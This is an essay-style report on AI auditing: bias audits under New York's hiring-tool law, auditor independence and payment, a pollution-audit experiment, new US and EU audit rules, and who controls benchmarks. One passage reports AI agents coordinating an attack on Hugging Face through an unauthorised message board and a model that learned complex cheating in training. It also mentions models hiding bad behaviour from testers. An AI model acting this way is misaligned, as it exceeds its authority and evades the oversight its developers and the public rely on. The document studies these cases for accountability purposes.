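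The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. These violations are unconfirmed, and one company can have several, so the count doesn't show how many companies broke the law. All 32 came from researchers' lists of companies with published audits, so the review didn't cover employers that published none.

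The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations without complaints or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had identified, so the biggest gap in enforcement remains.

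The city does not appear to have changed the audit rules since then. The department's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which lists the rules it plans to change between July 2026 and June 2027, includes nothing on hiring tools. *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not change private employers' duties.

Enforcement could still become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff, and that it is enforcing its laws more aggressively in general. It is unclear whether the department will devote those resources to hiring tools.

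### Why employers published so few audits

The narrow definition is probably the most important reason. Of the 26 employers that answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Those employers may not be typical, and some may have been wrong, but the rule makes this easy to claim and hard to disprove. Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying helped shape the definition. Wright and colleagues suggest that the law should cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result.

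Employers that knew the law applied to them still had reasons not to publish. At one violation a day, the fines come to at most about $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. A published impact ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for a plaintiff. If the EEOC withdraws its guidelines, federal action will become less likely, but private plaintiffs could still use the figures. Wright and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of a safe harbour that would give some protection to employers that publish. It would be difficult to offer that protection without taking away applicants' right to sue over real discrimination.

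Weak enforcement made these choices less risky, but it cannot alone explain the low number of audits, because even stricter inspectors would have to accept that some tools fall outside the law's definition. Missing data explains the audits' poor quality better than their scarcity, because an employer without enough records could use test data.

### What the law achieved

Few of these results would have become public without the law. Gerchick and colleagues turned them into an open dataset that researchers can use to compare tools, auditors and years. The published reports also exposed faults in the audits, such as random test scores, that nobody outside the companies could otherwise have discovered.

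The law may also have changed some employers' behaviour. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Wright and colleagues think the law's main benefit may be that it makes employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. Dropping a tool will not necessarily reduce discrimination, because the people who replace it may be more biased, and the law does not require anyone to measure their bias.

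Gerchick and colleagues propose some simple remedies. Employers would register each audit with the city, in a standard format, before using a tool, and the city would keep old audits online. Currently, an employer can replace last year's report at the same web address, and the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. A register would make it easy to see which employers had stopped publishing, but the city would still need to find out which unregistered employers use a tool that the law covers.

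## Who the auditors are, who pays them and who licenses them

New York City lets the employer or software vendor choose and pay the auditor, and it does not require the auditor to hold any qualification. Elsewhere, auditors range from firms that sell audits to researchers who audit systems without being asked.

### Kinds of auditor

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad survey of the field. It drew on survey answers from 152 people and interviews with ten leading practitioners. It also listed 189 organisations and 438 people, but the list probably overstates the number of working auditors, because it includes those who did closely related work as well as those who audited algorithms. The list predates several groups that now test the most capable ("frontier") models, such as Apollo Research (begun in 2023) and the AI Verification and Evaluation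 Research Institute (AVERI, begun in 2026). Newer counts, such as Gerchick and colleagues' collection of New York audits, cover only parts of the market.

| Kind of auditor | Usual work | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-audit firms, such as BABL AI | Impact ratios for hiring tools | The employer or vendor |
| Accounting and security firms, such as Schellman | Checks on a company's internal controls | The company |
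| Non-profit testers, such as METR and AVERI | Tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities or behaviour | Donors |
| Universities | Experiments and new methods | Universities and research funders |
| Newsrooms, such as ProPublica | Investigations, often of public agencies | Readers and foundations |
| Government institutes, such as NIST | Standard tests of many products | Taxpayers |

BABL AI bases its method on financial auditing, as its staff and co-authors explain in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Brown and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a vendor of software that scores résumés hires the firm for an audit under New York's law. In outline, the engagement would go like this:

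1. The firm and the vendor agree which tool, and which use of it, the audit covers.
2. The auditors turn the law into a list of specific criteria. One might be that the vendor has calculated scoring rates for every combination of sex and race.
3. The vendor submits documents, data and test results as evidence for each criterion.
4. The auditors check the evidence and go back to the vendor when something is missing or unclear.
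5. They write an opinion on whether the vendor has met the criteria, and an employer that uses the tool can post the summary.

The client supplies much of the evidence, so the audit is no more reliable than the auditors' checks in the fourth step. The opinion also depends on the criteria, and New York's criteria set no minimum impact ratio.

Accounting and security firms mostly examine whether a company has sound procedures and follows them. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of the security assessment firm Schellman describes a new product that pairs an accountant's standard examination of a company's data controls with a certificate for AI agents, which technical testers renew every quarter. Desai argues that these testers understand how models behave and accountants know how to judge controls and evidence, but that neither skill is enough to assess a whole AI system. Examining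 procedures alone can miss bias, because a company could follow a well-documented procedure for testing its hiring tool every month and still use a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5.

Non-profit testers concentrate on frontier models. In August 2026 AVERI reported on a trial in which it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the trial kept the prompts secret from Google. Google and AVERI put the model and the prompts, both encrypted, into a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware prevents even its operator from reading the data it is processing. Both organizations approved the code beforehand, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers.

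The method is promising, but AVERI had to accept some code it could not inspect, and Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was genuine. Google received the results in a confidential report, and the public learned only how the test worked.

AVERI took no payment for the trial. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind. METR, which measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, has a similar policy. Free use is less tempting than a fee, but a company can still withdraw it from a tester it dislikes.

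Academics and journalists don't need permission to publish, and they found many of the best-known cases, including the COMPAS error rates and the hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of health. They usually have less access than a hired firm and seldom check the same system every year. Government institutes can afford to do so. NIST has tested face recognition software for many years, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts on Gemini in the same kind of enclave that AVERI used. But government institutes' priorities can change with the government. In 2025 the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a different mission.

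### When the audited company chooses and pays

An auditor who hopes to be rehired next year can please the client without lying. Choosing a slightly different comparison group, a larger pool of data or a narrower scope may be enough to turn a bad result into an acceptable one, and each choice may be defensible by itself.

Letting companies choose their auditors is a problem even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a tool fails the four-fifths rule, but sampling error gives each audit a 20% chance of finding a ratio above 0.8. A company that commissions three audits on separate samples and publishes only the best has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting a pass. Auditors in New York told researchers that some companies do withhold results.

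Auditors have a reason to protect their reputations, because nobody would pay for a certificate known to be worthless. This is the usual defence of this arrangement, but it holds only if outsiders can tell a good audit from a bad one. In financial auditing they often could not. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's most respected accounting firms when it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. Enron collapsed the following year. Readers of AI audits are in a worse position than Enron's investors, because AI auditors have fewer common standards and many of their reports omit the data.

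There is also a reasonable case for making companies pay for audits, because they profit from the systems, and donors and taxpayers are unlikely to fund an audit of every hiring tool. The fee is less of a problem if someone other than the company chooses the auditor and checks the work.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Economists have tested that idea in India. The state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. They left 240 under the existing system and changed the rules for the other 233, which they chose at random:

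- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect of invented readings.

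Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest people. The factories also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audits.

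The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. An AI regulator that copied only the central fund might get much less of the benefit.

Bias audits of hiring tools resemble Gujarat's pollution audits quite closely. Many firms can do the work, the calculation is fairly standard, and the company being audited currently chooses its auditor. A regulator could repeat a random sample of audits from the original records. If it rechecked one audit in five and always recognised a false one, an auditor who falsified ten reports would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of being caught at least once.

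Some parts of Gujarat's scheme would be harder to copy in AI auditing. An engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney a few days later, but a second AI auditor would need the same applicants, the same version of the tool and the same definition of bias. Gujarat's factories also had a reason to pollute less once audits became accurate, because the regulator could punish those that broke the limit. New York's audit law sets no penalty for a biased result. Few organisations have the skills to test frontier models, so random assignment could send a company an auditor who lacks them.

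### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

Payment is only one way for a company to influence an audit. The outside investigators of the 2026 breach of Hugging Face took no money from OpenAI, according to the passage of their report quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. But they worked on terms OpenAI had agreed to.

OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that the company had not authorised. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, both METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They had six days to investigate seven agreed questions and covered only 26 June to 13 July 2026. They could not query the main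 model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report.

MINT Research recounts that the investigators reconstructed the message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But the scope, agreed on 29 July, excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training and how OpenAI could address it, which are among the most important questions for preventing another attack.

OpenAI answered part of the first question itself in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August, the same day as the outside report. Its analysis found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. The admission is more credible because it is damaging to OpenAI, but no outsider had checked it.

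The redactions seem to have done less harm than the scope. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. Readers have to trust the investigators about this, but they at least know that someone outside the company saw the removed material and judged whether it mattered. Other auditors could easily include a similar statement.

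METR afterwards called for deeper investigations of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. It also suggests quicker, narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts. The August inquiry fits this second description well, so treating it as a full investigation would be a mistake.

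### Proposals to make auditors more independent

The most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026), sets out rules for auditing frontier companies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies, and people would have to wait before moving from a company to an auditing job or back. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for lenient terms. Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's.

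The proposal grades audits on four levels, according to how much confidence they justify. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, which the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more internal information and examine the whole organisation. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Such grades would help readers who now see only the word "audited". Findings would also expire when their assumptions no longer held, for instance after a company changed its model.

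A shorter standard, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testers that includes METR and Transluce. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A small non-profit can negotiate more effectively with a large developer if other testers insist on the same conditions. But the standard is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes it can look for a tester that does not follow it.

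Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has also suggested two ways to pay for audits at scale. Companies could contribute to a common fund, or they could pay for their own audits without choosing the auditor. The second is closer to the Gujarat experiment, and either would make an auditor's next contract depend less on a favourable report. If membership of the common fund were voluntary, companies could threaten to leave after a harsh audit. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but somebody would still have to assign the auditors, and the largest companies would no doubt try to influence whoever did.

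Accreditation would cover auditors' competence as well as their independence. Brundage and colleagues want a programme with several tiers and specialities, so that an auditor qualified to examine information security would not automatically be qualified to test a model's behaviour. Expensive requirements could protect established firms and shut out the universities and newsrooms that have found many of the problems. A law could avoid this by requiring accreditation only for audits that a company uses to show compliance, so that anyone could still do research without it.

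The proposal would also create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw auditors' accreditation. It is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect financial auditors. The board's inspectors reported that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures overstate the industry's failure rate because inspectors pick many audits that look risky. Still, two decades of inspection have not made poor audits rare. No comparable figure exists for AI audits because no one inspects them.

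Many of the people who make these proposals would benefit from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* was written partly by staff of AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, which test models, and of UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which sell safety testing and certification. Apollo has separately argued that outsiders should examine how frontier models behave during training as well as testing the finished product, and it intends to do such work itself. Apollo may well be right, since a model could learn to hide bad behaviour before anyone tests the final version. But auditors have an interest in concluding that the world needs more audits, so it is worth looking for support from people who do not sell or conduct them. The Gujarat experiment is more persuasive partly because it comes from such people.

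### California's two laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The legislature had changed both considerably, so some descriptions of the early drafts do not match the final laws.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An academic who tests a chatbot from outside, as *Gender Shades* tested face products, would therefore probably not have to register.

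The law is closer to registration than to licensing. Applicants must describe their services, methods and any accreditations, but they do not have to pass an examination, and the state must publish a statement that it does not endorse them. It can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving the auditor a chance to respond. The main rules on independence are these:

- Auditors may not examine systems or controls that they helped to design or run.
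- They may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months.
- Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on its audit.
- Reasonable payment from the audited company does not in itself count as a conflict of interest.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version dropped this restriction, so an auditor can join the company as soon as the report is finished. Licensed accountants can meet the rules on independence and reporting by following their own profession's standards, which saves large accounting firms some of the cost of complying with a second set of rules.

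The auditor must give the company a report that describes the evidence, the deficiencies and anything the auditor could not assess. The law does not require the company to publish it. New York's law has faults, but it is stronger on publication.

The other law, SB 813, deals with the auditors' expertise. By January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating auditors as "independent verification organisations", based on their ability to assess AI risks and choose suitable measures. These organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but the amount cannot depend on the result (final text in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). They must report any relevant change in their funding every year.

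The bill's auditing scheme is voluntary for companies, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney. Early drafts offered companies a large incentive to take part, because courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it. This makes the scheme less attractive to developers but safer for the public, because under the early drafts a lenient certificate could have protected a company from people it had harmed.

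Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction, though it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments.

### The White House accord and Illinois

At the federal level, the only commitment to independent audits is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI) signed a White House accord with four commitments, including independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

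The accord contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed to some. The White House said they have until 31 December 2026 to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They must have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Awkwardly, the deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the deadline for setting standards for the controls they are supposed to check.

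Desai objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would gain from the minimum qualifications Desai recommends, but the objection is still sound. New York has already had problems with a rule that leaves this much to the company and its auditor.

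Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028 and publish a summary. AVERI endorsed the bill. It takes no cash from the companies, but it has an interest in more demand for its kind of work.

### Audit duties in the European Union

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit once a year. The auditor cannot have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months or have audited it for more than ten years in a row, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These limits are stricter than California's, but the company still chooses the auditor. The company must publish the report and explain what it will do about the recommendations. ChatGPT will be subject to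 the same requirements now that the European Commission has classed it as a very large search engine.

These audits can cover bias because discrimination is one of the systemic risks the companies have to assess. But an auditor might check only whether the company did its assessment properly, without measuring any disparity.

The EU's AI Act classes most hiring software as high-risk and requires developers to examine their training data for bias. Yet these developers will generally assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to give qualified independent evaluators enough access, information and time to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, as MINT Research notes. The code concerns severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, and it allows exceptions, for example when a company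 cannot find a qualified evaluator.

| Rule | Is an outside audit compulsory? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, for the hiring tools it covers | Bias by sex and race |
| California, AB 1405 | No, but it regulates those who do certain audits | Compliance with any state law |
| California, SB 813 | No | AI risks in general, mainly safety |
| White House accord | No, voluntary promise | Severe safety risks |
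| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, from 2028, for large frontier developers | Severe safety risks |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Yes, for the largest online services | Systemic risks, including discrimination |
| EU, AI Act's rules on hiring tools | Generally no | Data quality, bias and other risks |
| EU, code of practice | Only for companies that sign, with exceptions | Severe safety risks |

Neither of the California laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, mentions bias. AB 1405 would apply to a bias audit only if a company needed one to comply with another state law, and the agency that carries out SB 813 could choose to treat discrimination as an AI risk. Most of the new American rules responded to fears about frontier models, and they will mainly create work for testers of those models and do little for job applicants rejected by screening tools.

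## Does control over measurement give influence over AI governance?

New York's law makes auditors compare selection rates by sex and race but not by age, so an audit can comply with the law and miss a tool that rejects almost everyone over 50. The people who decided what to measure also decided whom the audits could help. Some scholars believe that decisions like this give influence over AI governance in general. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

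1. Officials can enforce a rule about AI only if they can measure whether a system meets it.
2. Turning "bias" or "safety" into a number requires choices on which reasonable people disagree.
3. The people who make these choices seldom have to answer for them.
4. Other people treat the resulting number as a neutral fact.

If all four are true, whoever chooses the measures helps shape the rules, often without anyone noticing. The hypothetical hiring tool from earlier had an impact ratio of 0.76 but made errors equally often for Black and white applicants. It would be banned under a law that required a ratio of at least 0.8 but allowed under one that required equal error rates.

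### Earlier work on numbers and authority

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that public officials turn to numbers when others do not trust their judgement. A calculation that follows fixed rules looks impartial, but the rules also limit what officials can do, so he saw numbers as a defence often used by people with weak authority. For example, he argued that the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, developed strict rules for comparing costs and benefits because railways, electricity companies and rival agencies kept challenging its projects.

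*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, describes the spread of auditing in Britain. Power argues that auditors often examine an organisation's internal controls instead of the quality of its work, and that organisations change what they do to be easier to audit. The audit may then reassure the public without telling them much.

*Measurement and Fairness* (2021), by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, applied ideas about measurement from the social sciences to algorithms. Nobody can observe fairness or medical need directly, so developers and auditors have to measure something else instead, as the developer of the hospital algorithm did with cost. Jacobs and Wallach argued that many harms come from a mismatch between the concept and what is measured in its place. They also pointed out that people disagree about what fairness means, so collecting better data cannot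 settle which measure is right.

### Evaluations in place of standards

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) applies the argument to current AI policy. A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something. Experts negotiate it, usually with companies, customers and regulators, and a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization publishes it. In most industries the standard comes first, and tests then show whether a product meets it.

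Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI researchers and companies publish tests before anyone has agreed what result is good enough, and then describe the tests as if they were standards. They call this the "standards metaphor". It gives the tests an authority that nobody has negotiated, and it moves decisions from specialists in civil rights or consumer protection towards AI experts.

Some benchmark makers are open about their political aims. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, wrote in July 2025 that it sees benchmarks as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers", and warned that a China-led benchmarking system could disadvantage American companies. It was commenting on the US government's new AI Action Plan, which Abdu and Jacobs say had taken up the foundation's agenda. OpenAI has described itself as "leading the way in safety", citing its own work on child safety,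 bias and elections. Abdu and Jacobs object that a company that writes tests in these fields can then pass for an expert in them.

Real standards have similar problems. Companies have pushed for complicated ones to keep competitors out, and since the 1980s small groups of firms have written some without wider consultation. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge this history and do not oppose evaluation itself. They want agreed standards to come before tests, and someone to represent the public when experts draw up either. Their evidence is mostly organisations' descriptions of themselves, which is better evidence that benchmark makers want influence than that they have it.

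### Rules with and without numbers

People who want more measurement also believe that officials depend on it. In *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, Jacob Steinhardt gives examples from other fields. Oil and gas companies leaked huge amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space, and the EU then required satellite-verified standards for fossil fuel imports. A machine that simulates driving on a road gave US regulators repeatable measurements of fuel use, which made fuel economy standards possible. Steinhardt thinks that public scores for flattery or deception by chatbots could make developers compete to reduce them. (Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, builds evaluation tools, so it would benefit from more demand for them.)

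These examples show that a new measurement can make a new rule possible, but bias is harder to measure than methane. Everyone agrees on what a tonne of methane is, and a satellite's owner can measure emissions without the polluter's permission.

Many rules can also be enforced without quantitative measurement. A government can ban a use of AI, make employers tell applicants about a hiring tool, or give people a right to have a human reconsider a decision. US law forbids deliberate discrimination, and a single incriminating email may be enough to prove it. Officials need measurements mainly for rules about how often something happens or how large a difference may be. These include rules about disparate impact and error rates, so the premise that governance requires measurement holds for most of what bias auditors do, but not for AI governance as a whole.

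### Whether testing delays regulation

If officials believe they can't regulate what they can't measure, poor measurement becomes a reason to wait. Abdu and Jacobs interpret Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as a case for delaying regulation. Amodei said that the science of testing and auditing AI was "in its infancy" and much less developed than for aeroplanes and cars, and called for funding to improve it. But in the passage they quote, he wants the funding so that a testing and auditing regime will work, which is at least as good a reason to start building the regime as to delay it.

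Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, criticise the organisations that test frontier models. They argue that tests can stop a dangerous model only if a law forbids its release, yet testing attracts money and talent that could go into campaigning for that law. They also object that testing leaves outsiders to show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe.

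Defenders of testing reply that legislators find it easier to require an audit that someone already knows how to do. They add that anyone who wants a new law normally has to make the case for it, and that a government can shift the burden of proof later. US drug law developed this way. After decades of weaker rules, a 1962 law required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked before selling it. But a public outcry over a drug disaster prompted that change, so the example also supports campaigners who think alarm moves legislators more than measurement does.

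Illinois's new audit law fits the defenders' account, since several groups were already testing frontier models when it passed. Nobody knows whether it would have failed without them. Waiting for better tests doesn't justify having no rules. A government can immediately require companies to keep records, report incidents and admit outside testers. These duties would also produce evidence for setting numerical limits later.

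### The "woke AI" order

People can have very different ideas of what counts as bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that covers large language models bought by federal agencies. MeriTalk reported that the order blames diversity, equity and inclusion for "the suppression or distortion of factual information" by AI. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, has warned that models built on those principles could cause "algorithmic discrimination", a phrase researchers had long used mainly for the unequal treatment of women and minorities.

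In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Models must meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires its developer not to deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

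Most auditors take bias to mean that a system treats some groups worse than others, but under the order it means that a model distorts facts or favours an ideology. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 stories about engineers and makes half of the engineers women. An auditor looking for stereotypes would probably approve, while an official applying the order might ask whether the developer had told the model to ignore the fact that most engineers are men.

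Under Vought's guidance, the government decides what "bias" means but leaves companies to measure it. The guidance sets no measure or threshold and does not require an outside audit. Agencies must ask the vendor for its acceptable use rules, a summary of the model, user guides, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also request the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts about political topics. These tests resemble résumé audits that vary the political party instead of the applicant's name, but the vendor chooses the pairs and decides how to score them.

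The order still has some force. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and the Department of Energy (2026) has passed the requirements on to its purchasing staff. But the order applies only to what the government buys, it does not repeal discrimination law, and Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The order also weakens the claim that the people who choose measures are unaccountable, because voters elected the president who signed it and can elect another who will revoke it. That accountability has not made the order's definition of bias any less disputed.

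### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Most AI tests come from people whom nobody elected. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied who controls what in an evaluation. They distinguish control over design, such as which harms to test and how to score them, from control over infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and access to models that a test requires. Three researchers read public documents on 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and rated how independently the African participants could work:

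| Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | 3 | None in one, not rated in two |
| Shared | Outsiders | 1 | Minimal |
| Africans | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
| Africans | Shared | 1 | Partial |
| Africans | Africans | 2 | High |
| Africans | Nobody (they ran no models) | 2 | Only for their written analysis |

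African researchers led the design of AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, but the project depended on temporary credits from two providers. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, controlled both the design and the computing for its speech recognition tests. No project reached a high rating by controlling the design alone.

Adan and colleagues admit that this pattern is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Some of their coding is also debatable. They count a foundation's grant as the evaluator's own resource but do not fully count a company's free credits, although a foundation can also decline to renew its support.

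Lack of computing power was not always the obstacle. A study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card, yet its African co-authors received credit only for collecting images.

Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests that an international network of government AI safety institutes ran in 2024 and 2025. In each test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya annotated answers in Kiswahili for the second test and wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third, but no public document shows it running a model. The same is true of Canada, a wealthy country, so national wealth does not fully explain the division of work. In the third test, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part and Kenya did not control the scoring, so the people best placed to notice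 scoring mistakes had little power to correct them.

The reports may omit some work, and Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles. The study is reasonable evidence that a few institutes control joint testing, but it did not examine whether that control gave them influence over any country's laws.

Tests may also miss problems that affect people who had no part in designing them. *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* (Deshmukh, 2026) notes that Western fairness benchmarks often miss stereotypes about caste in India. Caste is not among the nine traits in BBQ, for instance. Deshmukh calls for "evaluation sovereignty", meaning that countries should be able to design and check their own benchmarks.

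### Who makes benchmarks and who picks them

In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) tried to measure how concentrated influence over benchmarks is. They scored benchmarks in a public registry by how often papers cited them and how many programmers had bookmarked their code, then divided each score among the benchmark authors' institutions. The top institution held about 31% of the total, and the top three held nearly half. By comparison, the most prolific developer had produced about 17% of the AI models in a separate dataset. The United States, China and the United Kingdom together accounted for 83% of the benchmarks.

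The exact figures are unreliable. The researchers asked a language model to name each author's institution, and some of their results contradict each other. For example, they report a concentration index, the sum of every institution's squared share, of 0.042. A 31% share alone would add 0.31², or about 0.096. If the index is right, no institution's share can be above about 20%. The general finding that a few institutions attract much of the attention is more believable than any of the percentages.

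Cebrian and colleagues see advantages in concentration, because buyers and regulators can compare products if every developer reports results on the same test. In their simple simulation of how benchmarks become popular, even a low rate of new benchmarks stopped any one from dominating. In practice, the number of benchmarks has grown rapidly, but concentration has not clearly fallen.

AI developers advertise few of the same benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when they announced models in 2025. Of these, 146 (63%) each appeared in the announcements of only one developer. Even the most popular benchmark, which uses problems from a mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Buyers can therefore struggle to compare products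 even when a few benchmarks dominate research papers.

Developers wrote or helped write 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own results, about 16% of the total. They get more of their power from choosing which results to advertise and what to call them than from writing tests. For example, LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 54% of the announcements presented it as one.

None of the 231 benchmarks measured bias or safety. Developers usually report bias and safety tests in separate technical documents, which the study left out, so they may still have run them. But a buyer who reads only the announcements cannot compare models on bias.

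### Whether people take the numbers at face value

A flawed benchmark can remain popular. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse examined Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of its answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the mentions of the benchmark that Baack and colleagues found came after that estimate. Developers evidently expected the score to impress people, though this does not prove that it did.

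People who work with benchmarks have many doubts about them. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), researchers interviewed practitioners about how useful benchmarks were. They labelled 76 passages as describing problems with existing benchmarks and 8 as describing benefits, though these counts depend partly on what the interviewers asked.

Opponents with something to lose from a measurement also examine it closely. Northpointe disputed ProPublica's comparison of false positive rates in detail, which it could do because it had the same data. A number is more likely to go unchallenged when outsiders cannot recalculate it, as with the New York audit whose public version omitted the number of applicants in each group.

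### When a measure changes what happens

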